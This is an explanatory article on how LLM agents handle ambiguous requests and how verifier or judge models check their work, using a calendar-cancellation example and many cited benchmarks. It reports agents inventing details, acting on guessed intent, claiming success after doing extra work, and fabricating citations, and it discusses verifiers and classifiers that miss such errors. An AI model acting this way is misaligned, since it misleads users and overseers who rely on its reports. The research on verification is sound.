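# Ambiguous tasks and the reliability of checking one language model with another

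## Ambiguous tasks, hallucination and checking by a second model

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. With tools such as a calendar, a web browser or a command line, it can also act on a request by taking a series of steps and then report what it did. A model that does a task, whether by answering or by acting, is called an agent. Agents make mistakes, and people cannot read everything they produce, so developers often have a second model, the verifier, check the agent's work and accept or reject it. This decision is called the verdict.

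Checking one model with another works best when the task is clear. Suppose a user has a team meeting at 10:00 on Thursday and a client call at 15:00, and writes "Cancel my Thursday meeting", meaning the client call. The agent cancels the team meeting and reports that it has finished. The verifier compares the request with the result, finds that a Thursday meeting has been removed from the calendar, and accepts the result. Neither model has obviously malfunctioned, and no deception is involved, but the wrong meeting has been cancelled and the client call is still scheduled.

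### Ambiguity, underspecification and vagueness

In everyday speech, people use "ambiguous" for several different problems. Strictly, an expression is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings. "Move Thursday's meeting forward an hour" is ambiguous because some people use "forward" to mean earlier and others use it to mean later. A request is underspecified when it lacks a needed detail. "Schedule a meeting with Jack" is clear English but doesn't give a time. A word is vague when its meaning has no clear boundary. An agent told to "decline my long meetings" can safely decline a three-hour meeting and keep a ten-minute one, but a fifty-minute meeting may or may not count as long. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, calls such doubtful instances borderline cases and gives the example of a man 180 cm tall, where there is no absolute answer to whether he is tall.

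Specialists disagree about how to distinguish ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification. Kennedy, in *Ambiguity and Vagueness*, treats ambiguity and vagueness as distinct kinds of uncertainty about interpretation. Égré counts vagueness in words as a form of ambiguity in which the candidate meanings are close together ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm"), whereas the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated. *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (2024) treats underspecification as the wider class that includes ambiguity, because something outside an ambiguous sentence has to select the reading. For an agent, the distance between the candidate meanings probably matters more than the label. A slightly wrong threshold for "long" affects only a few borderline meetings, while the wrong sense of "forward" sends the user to a meeting at the wrong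 time.

By the strict standard, "my Thursday meeting" is not ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) discusses a similar case, "Jane's sister will come to visit", which people sometimes call ambiguous when Jane has several sisters. The entry attributes this to loose usage, because the phrase has one meaning and merely fails to specify which sister. For an agent, though, it matters whether it could reasonably do two different things. A task is therefore ambiguous if its wording and context allow two or more readings (possible interpretations) that call for different results. The Thursday request is ambiguous by this definition, but the same wording would not be if the calendar held only one meeting that day.

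A second reading that is technically possible does not always make a task ambiguous. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) introduces *RegretBench*, a test of when models ask clarifying questions. The test includes a question only if no one interpretation is overwhelmingly dominant and the answer differs meaningfully between interpretations. If one of the two Thursday entries were a recurring lunch break, most people would know which one the user meant, and asking would be a nuisance.

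In research on agents, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "underspecification" as the umbrella term for ambiguity, where the information supports several reasonable interpretations, and missingness, where a key requirement is absent. One of its tasks, when fully specified, asks for a line count of a file. The ambiguous version asks for a suitable summary, and the version with missing information names the file without saying what to produce. Across five models, each running in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools), agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with a full specification, 25.0% with an ambiguous goal and 12.5% with a missing one. These figures do not separate wrong guesses from sensible caution, because an agent that stopped to ask got no answer and usually left the task unfinished.

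There is some evidence that models internally represent the distinction between ambiguous and general terms. Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, trained small models from scratch on recipes and children's stories after merging pairs of words into invented ones. "Structure" and "marmelade" became "structalade", an artificial ambiguous word, while "mango" and "papaya" became "papango", an artificial general term. In context, the models' internal representations of the ambiguous words settled on one meaning, while those of the general terms stayed general. The study covered only single words in very small models, so it doesn't show whether a large agent would leave "my Thursday meeting" unresolved until the calendar forces a choice.

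### Hallucination, including invented intentions

Hallucination is content that a model states as fact but that neither its input nor facts about the world support. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) divides it into failures of factuality and failures of faithfulness. In a failure of factuality, the model contradicts or invents facts about the world, for example by making up a court case. In a failure of faithfulness, the output departs from the prompt, including its instructions, from the supplied context or from the model's own reasoning.

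Those categories were developed for single answers. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes how researchers extended the idea of hallucination to agents' actions. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) includes cases of "acting on extrapolated user intentions that go beyond the stated task". *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark on business software, has a label for invented names, identifiers and timestamps that an agent asserts as true without support in the user's input or the record of the run. A scheduling test in *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (2026) requires a calendar event with a date, a start time, a duration and attendees, and gives no credit for a field that the system made up.

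*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest argument for putting an invented wish in the same class as an invented court case. It distinguishes intent, which is what the responsible people want, from the recorded requirements, which only approximate it. An agent that calls a nonexistent software package acts as if the package existed, and an agent that silently drops duplicate refund requests, when nobody asked for that, acts as if the requirements included such a rule. In both cases the model fills a gap with something plausible and treats it as fact. The practical difference is that anyone can look up a package, whereas intent, as Krentsel and colleagues note, has no authoritative recorded form.

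A wrong guess is not automatically a hallucination. If the agent had told the user that there were two Thursday meetings and that it had cancelled the 10:00 one on a guess, the cancellation would still have been wrong, but the report would have been true. The agent's fabrication was to treat the 10:00 meeting as the one the user had asked about. Definitions of hallucination differ on lucky guesses. If an agent books thirty minutes with Jack, the user may have wanted thirty minutes without ever mentioning a length. Krentsel and colleagues would find nothing fabricated, because they test a requirement against the user's intent. *Agent-Diff* would count the length as fabricated, because it tests a value against the record. The stricter test is more informative about reliability, since the same agent will fill in the same gap for the next user, who may want an hour.

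### The verifier and its verdict

A verifier receives the request, the finished or proposed work, and perhaps a trajectory, the record of the agent's steps. Some verifiers return yes or no. *E-valuator* (2025) considers verifiers that give each action a score, which stands in for the probability that the run will end in a correct result. A cut-off then turns the score into a verdict.

The second model can be the same model, called again with instructions to check the work rather than do it. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) used one version of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, as one of its two agents, the simulated customer, the verifier that guarded actions and the judge of 2,160 finished episodes.

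Verifiers also differ in the evidence they get. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes one that inspects the machine itself after the agent stops. In one run, the user had asked for a single video, but the agent recorded three clips and claimed success. Two rival verifiers passed it, although the media store showed the extra clips. In another run, the rivals failed an agent whose playback queue was correct, as the app's database confirmed. This kind of access would help only partly with the Thursday request. The calendar would show that the 10:00 meeting was gone and the 15:00 call remained, which hints that the agent had to choose between them, but it would not show which one the user meant.

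Developers use verifiers at several points, including before an action is carried out. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that reviews each tool call by the company's programming agent before it runs, looking for destructive actions such as mass deletion of files. Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) quotes documentation saying that the classifier also "decides whether the action matches what you asked for", which requires it to judge the user's intention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that this mode would become the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, so an automated check now replaces the approval that many users used to give at each step.

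Other verifiers judge a task after it ends, as in *VeriCUA*, or score models in benchmarks. Verifiers are also used in reinforcement learning, where a model produces attempts, each attempt is scored, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards higher scores. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists human preferences, AI evaluators and executable tests as sources of these scores. A wrong verdict during training can affect later versions of the agent. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, recommends model judges for tasks "too ambiguous for closed-form rules". Verifiers therefore tend to judge the tasks whose goals are hardest to define.

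### False accepts, false rejects and precision

A verifier can err by accepting wrong work (a false accept) or rejecting correct work (a false reject). The invented counts below describe a verifier that judged 100 pieces of work.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct work | 76 | 4 (false rejects) | 80 |
| Wrong work | 8 (false accepts) | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

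The false accept rate is the share of wrong work that passes, here 8 of 20, or 40%. The false reject rate, which *E-valuator* calls the false alarm rate, is the share of correct work that fails, here 4 of 80, or 5%. Precision is the share of accepted work that is correct, here 76 of 84, or about 90%. Someone who sees only the accepted work mostly cares about precision, which depends on both error rates and on how much of the work was correct to begin with. Precision is high in this example, even though the verifier accepted 40% of the wrong work, because 80 of the 100 results were correct before checking.

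Published false positive rates do not always measure the share of wrong runs that were accepted. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a recheck of 30 runs from AgentRewardBench, a dataset of agent runs with human labels. An expert found 8 false positives, including a run in which the agent had to find the item whose image was a desktop screenshot but chose a mobile one. The paper gives 8 out of 30 as a false positive rate of 0.27. Since the sample appears to consist of runs that the earlier annotators had passed, this figure is the share of accepted runs that were wrong, and corresponds to a precision of about 73%. The false accept rate would need all the wrong runs as its denominator, including those the annotators caught.

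"Correct" also needs a standard, and for an ambiguous task the choice of standard decides the count. Krentsel and colleagues define a false acceptance against intent: the evaluator passes the work although the work violates what the responsible people want. They distinguish this from an evaluator that simply fails to enforce a written requirement. The verifier in the Thursday case enforced the written requirement without error, because a Thursday meeting did disappear. A benchmark that marked the run against the wording would put it in the top left cell of the table. Judged by what the user wanted, it belongs in the cell below. (In some cases even intent does not settle the matter and more than one verdict is defensible, a condition that researchers call rating indeterminacy.)

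### Why checking is often easier than doing

The case for a second model rests on the old observation that recognising a solution takes less work than finding one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that finding a solution means searching a vast space of possibilities, while checking means testing one candidate. Anyone with a perfect checker could in principle build a solver by proposing candidates and testing each until one passes, so the difference between the two is the work of searching. Whether some method can always avoid that search is the open problem of P versus NP.

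Measurements on mathematics partly support the idea that checking is easier than solving. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to difficult open-ended problems, step by step, and compared their judgments with human annotators' labels. The share of steps that a model judged correctly was consistently higher than the share it had written correctly, with the reverse true on only a few problems. A checker that approved every step would score exactly the share of steps that were right, so the models did better than that trivial checker, though on problems where everyone agrees what counts as a valid step. Checking is easier still with an answer key. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives every model in its grading pipeline the reference answer, the reference solution or both, and points out that grading this way is strictly easier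 than producing a proof.

The advantage holds only under certain conditions. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) links it to errors that violate a definite standard: syntax, arithmetic, cited evidence or a formal specification. *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds that, for factual knowledge, it is robust only when exposure to the facts in training falls within a certain range. The advantage can also reverse when many answers are acceptable. In a graph theory example from *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), the solver can output two graphs with different numbers of edges, which guarantees that the graphs are different, whereas a checker has to handle any pair it receives, including pairs that are hard to tell apart.

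An ambiguous task weakens the checker's advantage for another reason. Doing a task involves working out what the user wants, searching for a way to achieve it, and then carrying it out. The checker can skip the search, but it must still work out what the user wants before it can test a candidate. In a hard proof, nearly all the difficulty lies in the search, so the checker gains a great deal. Cancelling a meeting takes one call to the calendar, so nearly all the difficulty of the Thursday request lies in deciding which meeting the user meant. The checker has to decide that from the same four words as the agent.

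Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, a single-author preprint with modest experiments, raises the underlying question of who declared the condition that the verdict is about. In conventional program verification, a person writes the specification and the checker takes it as given. With language models, the specification may itself come from a model. If the agent reports that it cancelled the Thursday team meeting as requested, and the verifier relies on that report to establish what the user requested, then the agent has supplied the standard for its own work. A more capable verifier would not necessarily do better. Kang and colleagues class inherent ambiguity in a phrase with the uncertainty that more training data cannot remove. Only the user, or some record of what the user said earlier, can supply the missing fact that the user meant the 15:00 call.

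## What a model does when a task leaves something open

An agent told to "Cancel my Thursday meeting" when there are two meetings on Thursday can ask which one the user means, stop, or pick one. If it picks one, the mistake usually develops in four steps. The model forms a likely reading from the wording, the context and what it learned in training. It takes an action that makes sense only if that reading is right, such as deleting the 10:00 entry. It fills in whatever else the action needs, perhaps an apology to the team on the user's behalf. Then it reports success without mentioning that there was a choice.

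The steps are easiest to see in deep research agents, which search the web many times and then write a long report with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) made research questions from three benchmarks less specific by cutting their scope, swapping technical terms for general words, or dropping the user's stated preferences. They then compared how three agents handled the full and reduced questions. With a reduced question, the agents took fewer of their search terms from the user. In most comparisons, more of the terms were absent from the question, the earlier searches and the retrieved documents, so the model presumably supplied them from its training.

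One question was about inhaled tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the researchers removed the reference to tonsil surgery, the agent wrote mostly about bleeding from the lungs, and its score against the original question's rubric (a written list of criteria for a good answer) fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Across one benchmark, GPT-5.4's average score fell from 0.610 to 0.215 when the researchers removed all three kinds of detail from the questions. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because the rubrics still covered details that no system could have recovered.

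Vagueness affected the citations much less. In GPT-5.4's reports, 70.9% of the cited documents supported the claims attached to them when the question was complete, and 68.8% did when it was at its vaguest, a difference that was not statistically significant. When detail was missing, the agent's sources were about as sound as before, but its report answered a question the user hadn't asked. Someone who checks such a report by following its footnotes will not discover that it answers the wrong question.

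### Asking, guessing and stopping

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents take this path in DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software. Each of their 69 tasks has one correct action. The environment stays the same while the instruction varies in how clearly it states the action, how precisely it identifies the object and how much damage a mistake could do. A vague instruction may refer to "the old one" when several objects fit. A program compares the system before and after the run, so the main scores don't depend on a model's judgment.

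The agents changed a wrong object or did more than the task required in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, depending on the combination of model and harness. Among the runs in which they acted, the range was 55.8% to 67.8%. The paper's abstract gives this higher range as a share of all runs, but this conflicts with its results table. How precisely the instruction identified the object mattered most. When it named a unique object, 67.9% of the runs with an action were fully correct, compared with 8.6% when the description was vaguest.

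Models differed widely in what they did instead of guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 38.3% of runs in one harness and 44.5% in another, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% and acted in 83.0%. Outright refusals never exceeded 2.5%. The same model could also behave differently in different harnesses. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but in 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that an explicit tool for asking the user explains the gap, but they did not test this separately.

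Pu, Lee and colleagues did provide such a tool in *LHAW* (2026). They deleted one or two details from longer tasks and let the agents question a simulated user who knew what was missing. The table gives their results for two of the three benchmarks. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded, which is a generous standard for a user who gets only one attempt.

| Model | Tool-use tasks: runs with a question | Success without and with asking | Coding tasks: runs with a question | Success without and with asking |
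|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42%, 74% | 81% | 69%, 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39%, 71% | 11% | 79%, 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46%, 72% | 12% | 69%, 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44%, 65% | 0% | 73%, 72% |

Three of the four models asked questions often in the tool-use tasks and rarely or never in the coding tasks. Asking less may make some sense in coding, since a code repository often contains clues to a missing detail. But GPT-5.2 kept asking and gained 22 percentage points, so the others probably failed to ask questions that would have helped.

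Newer models still don't routinely ask for clarification. Huang and colleagues tested five, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Averaged over the models, agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of the underspecified runs in three harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth. The two GPT models had the highest success rates when the specification was complete, but the two lowest when it was not. However, the benchmark's success rates, including these, count sensible caution against an agent.

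### Failing to notice and failing to act

An agent that guesses may not have noticed the ambiguity, or may have noticed it and carried on. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) distinguished these cases by giving models ambiguous and unambiguous questions in different settings, including one where the model simply answered and another where it judged whether the question was ambiguous. Models often recognised ambiguity when asked to look for it, but they overwhelmingly gave a direct answer when asked the question itself. Adding retrieved documents made the questions easier to answer and the models even less likely to ask for clarification.

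Wen and colleagues sorted their agents' behaviour on reduced questions into three classes. On the vaguest questions from one benchmark, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 18.1% of runs, stated an assumption and went on in 7.6%, and showed no sign of noticing the ambiguity in 74.3%. The two agents with specialised training showed no sign of noticing it in 87.2% and 92.8% of runs. But these labels are based on the agent's written reasoning and answer, so a model that could have identified the ambiguity when asked, as in Su and Cardie's test, would still count as unaware if it never mentioned it.

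In three of the four conditions, runs in which the model stated an assumption lost more quality than runs in which it showed no sign of noticing the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that models may notice only the more serious gaps, which would make those runs worse from the start. If so, stating the assumption did no harm, but it didn't supply the missing information either.

Agents notice some gaps more easily than others. Pu and colleagues found that vague wording could cause agents more trouble than deleted information. A phrase like "the file" often led to a confident wrong assumption, whereas a missing reference could prompt a question. In the DevOps tests, agents asked more often as the object's description became vaguer, since they could see the candidates and ask which one the user meant. An unclear purpose had a less regular effect. In the Claude Code harness, Haiku's rate of asking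 rose from 30.2% to 63.1% as the purpose became less clear, then fell to 49.6% at the vaguest level, perhaps because there was no longer a specific question to ask.

An unstated rule is the hardest gap to notice. When Huang and colleagues left out a restriction, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as with a full specification, and every completed run broke the restriction. This is a severe test, because an agent can't be expected to guess every private rule, but it shows why a finished task is weak evidence that the agent understood what the user would allow.

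### Why models guess

One explanation is that training and testing reward answers. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" scores nothing, so guessing is always the better strategy. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Under the first rule, a model that guesses between two equally likely readings of an ambiguous task scores half a point on average, while one that asks the user scores nothing unless someone replies and the test lets it continue.

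According to earlier research summarised in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (Niimi, 2026), training on human preferences encourages confident but unreliable answers because it penalises "I don't know". Ji and colleagues likewise argue that rewards for completing tasks select for agents that act. *MIRAGE-Bench* offers the related explanation that training on open-ended conversation teaches models to continue with something plausible, which does more damage when the continuation is an action. All three explain behaviour that the researchers observed or read about. None of the researchers trained otherwise identical models under different scoring rules, which would test the explanations directly.

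Rewards explain why a model would stay silent about a gap it had noticed. A model may fail to notice a gap simply because it has had little practice spotting them. Wen and colleagues point out that developers typically train and evaluate research agents on complete questions. An agent trained this way rarely meets an incomplete question, and nothing in its training teaches it to distinguish facts that a search can find from facts that only the user knows.

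The first guess is then hard to correct, because a language model produces each new step from the text before it, including its own earlier steps. Once it has written "the team meeting at 10:00", it treats that meeting as part of the task. *MIRAGE-Bench* describes an agent that had to message two colleagues, Mike and Mark. It tried to switch from Mike's conversation to Mark's, but the switch failed and the screen still showed Mike's. The agent continued as if the switch had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike. The agent was wrong about the screen rather than the user's wishes, but it likewise persisted in its mistake despite plain evidence.

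*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gives an idea of how quickly a wrong start becomes hard to correct. In more than 6,000 runs, the researchers supplied the correct missing information at chosen points during long tasks. Clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10% of the run, when the success rate over three attempts dropped from 0.78 to the level without clarification. Information about inputs, such as which data to use, stayed useful until roughly halfway. The results fit early commitment but don't prove it, because an agent might understand a late correction and have too few steps left to act on it, or no way to undo what it has done.

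### Impossible tasks and the effect of more reasoning

If models guess because they answer too quickly, extra reasoning should help. Many recent models can write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and some tests compare the same or closely related models with and without this reasoning.

*MIRAGE-Bench* ran agents until they reached a point where hallucination was likely, saved everything the agent could see there, and had various models choose the next action. A judge model marked each action as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated, and matched human labels in about 76% of a sample. The models hallucinated in 35% to 65% of cases where the goal was impossible, such as filling in a field that didn't exist, and in 5% to 49% of cases where the instructions were ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use because *MIRAGE-Bench* deliberately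 used situations prone to cause hallucination, and the models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

DeepSeek's reasoning model hallucinated less often than its ordinary chat model on impossible goals (35% against 60%). The gap was larger on poorly specified instructions (5% against 42%), but the reasoning model's average score there was only slightly higher (0.518 against 0.477, on a scale from 0 to 1). Because an incomplete action also earns partial credit, the small gain implies that when the reasoning model avoided hallucinating, it mostly kept exploring and seldom pointed out the problem. It did worse than the chat model when a colleague asked the agent something it had no way of knowing, hallucinating in 43% of those cases compared with 27%. These comparisons are rough because some cases were too long for the models, so neither completed the full test.

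Niimi's experiment shows one way reasoning can make matters worse. He asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to list ten famous journal articles on each of 25 topics in computer science, a field where many of the best-known papers appeared at conferences. With reasoning off or at its minimum, 74.8% of GPT-5.2's entries and 66.0% of Gemini's were real conference papers or preprints instead of journal articles. With reasoning on, these figures fell to 13.2% and 26.0%. But the models altered more real papers to look like journal articles, for example by moving a conference paper to an invented journal issue, and they made up more papers entirely. Overall accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 2, rose slightly for GPT-5.2 (1.48 to 1.56) and fell for Gemini (1.57 to 1.37).

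The prompt required ten complete entries and no explanation, so the models had no permitted way to report that they couldn't fill the list honestly. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether reasoning makes a model more willing to decline. It does suggest that reasoning helps a model meet the prompt's explicit requirements, though the answer may be less truthful as a result. The resulting errors are also harder to spot. A reader can easily see that a conference paper doesn't belong in a list of journal articles, but if the model gives the paper a false journal name, the reader has to look it up to find the mistake.

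Writing a plan first seems to help a model notice missing details, which is useful only when those details matter and the model has someone to ask. Pu and colleagues compared ways of prompting GPT-5.2 on office tasks, and the model asked the most questions when it had to write a plan first. On tasks that agents could not complete without the missing detail, two of the more elaborate methods led to about four percentage points more progress than simpler ones. Across all the tasks, however, the simplest prompt had the highest success rate.

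Web search doesn't replace the missing detail either. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) collected 653 questions with images from Korean online forums and paired each with a more explicit version. For example, "How do I remove this?" became a question about the metal fitting left behind by a ceiling hook. GPT-5 scored 48.0% on the originals and 57.6% on the rewrites. Web search raised its score on the originals by 7.6 points, less than the 9.6-point gain from the rewrites without search. The rewrites also put part of the image into words, so some of the gain may come from the image being easier to interpret. The test scored only accuracy and didn't record whether a model asked for the missing detail or guessed.

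### When guessing is reasonable

Choi and colleagues' results also give one reason for a model to guess. GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model, gained 21.7 points from the explicit wording, more than twice as much as GPT-5. Larger models apparently infer more of what people leave unsaid, and users rely on this. Someone who asks for a table at seven, for example, probably means the evening and would find being asked tiresome.

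People also guess when wording is ambiguous. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compares people with language models in task-oriented dialogues. The people rarely asked for clarification and preferred to act on a presumed meaning, while the models sometimes asked. Unresolved ambiguities could cause problems later and force the speakers to clarify. Clarifying late is easy in a conversation, but an agent that works alone for an hour may finish before anyone notices the misunderstanding.

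Some missing details do no harm. In about a third of the coding tasks that Pu and colleagues selected, agents reliably worked out the missing detail and succeeded. This was true of only 15 of the 233 candidates in their office tasks. Their method favoured details that were important and hard to guess, so the omissions in everyday requests are probably less damaging than either figure suggests.

Questions also interrupt the user and delay the work. *Asking What Matters* (2026), on software tasks, warns that surplus questions can bring in irrelevant or unusable information that cancels out their benefit. Models respond to hints about how willing the user is to be interrupted. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a supervisor was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions over 300 runs. When they described the user as a busy executive, it asked 124. The number of questions fell by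 more than half, while the gain in partial progress from asking fell by about a third, from 25.6 to 16.7 percentage points.

A sensible rule is to guess when one reading is very likely or a mistake is easy to undo, and to ask when the expected damage outweighs the interruption. The agents in Ji and colleagues' tests acted almost as often when a mistake would reach a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%), so they did not follow the second half of this rule.

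## How a verifier judges a task that has more than one reading

A verifier that checks an agent's work on "Cancel my Thursday meeting" also has to interpret the request. The agent could have asked the user to clarify, but most verifiers can only accept, reject or give a score. The verdict depends on working out what the user asked for, turning that into criteria, and looking for evidence that the work meets them, though a model may do all of this in one pass.

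Suppose the agent cancelled the 10:00 team meeting. The verifier may interpret "my Thursday meeting" as any meeting on Thursday, in which case cancelling either one would do. It may also interpret the phrase as the team meeting specifically, or as the client call, and nothing in the wording would rule out either reading. Even if it identifies both meetings, it must still judge the agent by a criterion the user didn't state. The run passes if the criterion is that exactly one Thursday meeting was cancelled, but fails if the criterion is that the agent confirmed the choice before deleting anything.

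The chosen reading then guides the search for evidence. A verifier that has settled on the team meeting checks whether the 10:00 slot is empty, finds that it is, and stops. An earlier message saying that the client had postponed would show that this reading was wrong, but the verifier has no particular reason to look for such a message. A more thorough verifier may find mixed evidence, such as a report in which the agent mentioned the other meeting but only after deleting the team meeting, and it still has to give a single verdict.

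In Choi and colleagues' test with questions from Korean forums, a model turned each forum answer into a checklist of one to five criteria, and human annotators rewrote the unclear ones. For a photograph of a device near a steering wheel, one criterion was whether the answer identified it as a driver monitoring camera. A second model, GPT-5 Mini, then marked each criterion as met (1 point), partly met (0.5) or not met (0), and had to copy a line from the answer as evidence. People had settled what a correct answer should contain before GPT-5 Mini began judging, and a verifier in everyday use rarely has that help. The half point doesn't record ambiguity, since an answer that partly meets a criterion is different from one that fully meets it on one reading and fails it on another.

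### Criteria that conflict

A verifier can understand every criterion correctly and still lack a basis for its verdict. Suppose a rubric asks for a final message that is both open about what the agent did and concise. One message explains that there were two Thursday meetings and names the one the agent cancelled, scoring 9 out of 10 for openness and 4 for concision. Another says only "Done" and scores 3 and 9. If openness has weight *w* and concision has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are 4 + 5*w* and 9 − 6*w*, so the longer message scores higher only if *w* is above about 0.45. If the rubric doesn't give weights, the verifier can't tell which message is better. If "Done" had scored 3 on both criteria, the longer message would score higher at every weight.

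*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) applies this test to verifiers that score or compare texts, which researchers usually call judges. It counts a verdict as supported only if every permitted weighting leads to it. The judges picked winners even when the rubric supported neither response. 577 of these picks stayed the same when the responses swapped places, and in all of them the judge chose the response that won on more criteria, although the experiment had banned choosing that way. Such a judge can still agree with people often if they happen to make the same trade-off. But someone who cares far more about openness than brevity would not learn from the verdict that the judge had counted the two criteria equally.

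### Judges that apply their own criteria

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a critical review of model judges, collects evidence that judges also depart from the individual criteria they receive. In one study it cites, Hu and colleagues found that models confused separate qualities, such as fluency and relevance, and frequently relied on their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt. In another, Feuer and colleagues found that judges implicitly weighted some criteria more heavily than others and scored them inconsistently as a result.

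In the calendar example, a verifier asked to rate only the politeness of the agent's message might lower the rating because it judges that the agent cancelled the wrong meeting. Even if the verifier is right about the meeting, the score no longer measures only politeness, and the user can't tell how much of it reflects the choice of meeting.

Researchers cause some of the mismatch. SummEval is a set of news summaries with human ratings that many studies use to test judges. Its annotators rated five summaries together for fluency on a scale from 1 to 5, using a definition that covered only the quality of individual sentences. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three later papers that tested judges on the same criterion. One used the original definition but added a confusing reference to "disfluency", a term for a problem with speech. Another used its own definition and a scale from 1 to 3.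 The third had judges pick the more fluent summary, or give a score from 1 to 10, without defining fluency. A judge may therefore disagree with the annotators because its instructions were different.

The wording of a criterion may also influence verdicts, regardless of the work being judged. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) analysed rubrics from two benchmarks, HealthBench and ResearchRubrics, and found a signal in the rubric text alone that correlated with the judges' outputs. Judges may be taking shortcuts based on the wording, or some criteria may be easy to meet and their wording may show this. The study doesn't identify the cause.

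A common precaution is to have the judge consider one criterion at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this in its main tests to avoid halo effects, in which a good or bad impression on one criterion affects the ratings on the others. Separate judgments might prevent a view about the wrong meeting from affecting the politeness score. The judge still has to interpret each criterion, and someone has to decide how to combine the results.

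### Rating indeterminacy

Researchers usually test whether a judge applies a criterion properly by comparing its labels with people's. Several raters must each choose one label per item, and the researchers combine these choices into a single "gold" label and count how often the judge matches it. This assumes that each item has one correct label. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, an earlier workshop paper, points out that an item may not have one, either because the instruction leaves out context or because a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined.

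Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied how to validate a language model judge when more than one rating is reasonable. If a rater finds "accept" and "reject" equally reasonable but has to pick one, the record looks the same as if the rater had been certain. The researchers propose that each rater instead give a "response set" of every label the rater considers reasonable.

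The ten invented runs below show the difference. The raters judge whether the agent did what the user asked, and they see only the request, the calendar and the agent's actions.

| Runs | Forced human label | All acceptable labels | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 runs: one Thursday meeting, which the agent cancelled | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 2 runs: two Thursday meetings, one of which the agent cancelled without asking | Reject | Accept or reject | Accept | Reject |
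| 2 runs: the agent cancelled a Wednesday meeting | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept |

Each judge matches the forced label in eight of the ten runs, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is about 0.55 for both. These scores therefore give no basis for choosing between the judges. When the raters record every acceptable label, all ten of Judge A's verdicts are defensible, but Judge B has passed two runs that no rater would accept.

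Guerdan and colleagues recommend a finer measure, for which the judge also lists every label it finds acceptable. For one of the runs with two meetings, suppose 80% of people include "accept" in their response set and 90% include "reject". A judge that always lists both labels differs from these shares by 0.2 and 0.1, so its squared error is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. A judge that always lists only "reject" has an error of 0.64 + 0.01 = 0.65. The average error over all the items measures how closely the labels the judge accepts match those people accept.

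Forcing two raters to choose one label can also make them seem to disagree more than they do. A person and a judge may both treat a case as open, but when forced to choose, the person rejects and the judge accepts. They then differ only in how they break the tie. On the fluency of summaries, Guerdan and colleagues estimated that a judge that had chosen the negative label would also have accepted the positive one about 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the model.

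Their experiments covered 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, mostly from 2024 or earlier. They selected judges by various measures of agreement with people, then tested them on two practical jobs: deciding which outputs to block and estimating what share of outputs had a given property. Judges selected with forced labels performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. By one standard measure, GPT-3.5 Turbo was the best judge of fluency, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best at estimating the share of fluent summaries. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 0.28 to the error in that share, on a scale from 0 to 1. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the judge with the highest Cohen's kappa was also the best in practice.

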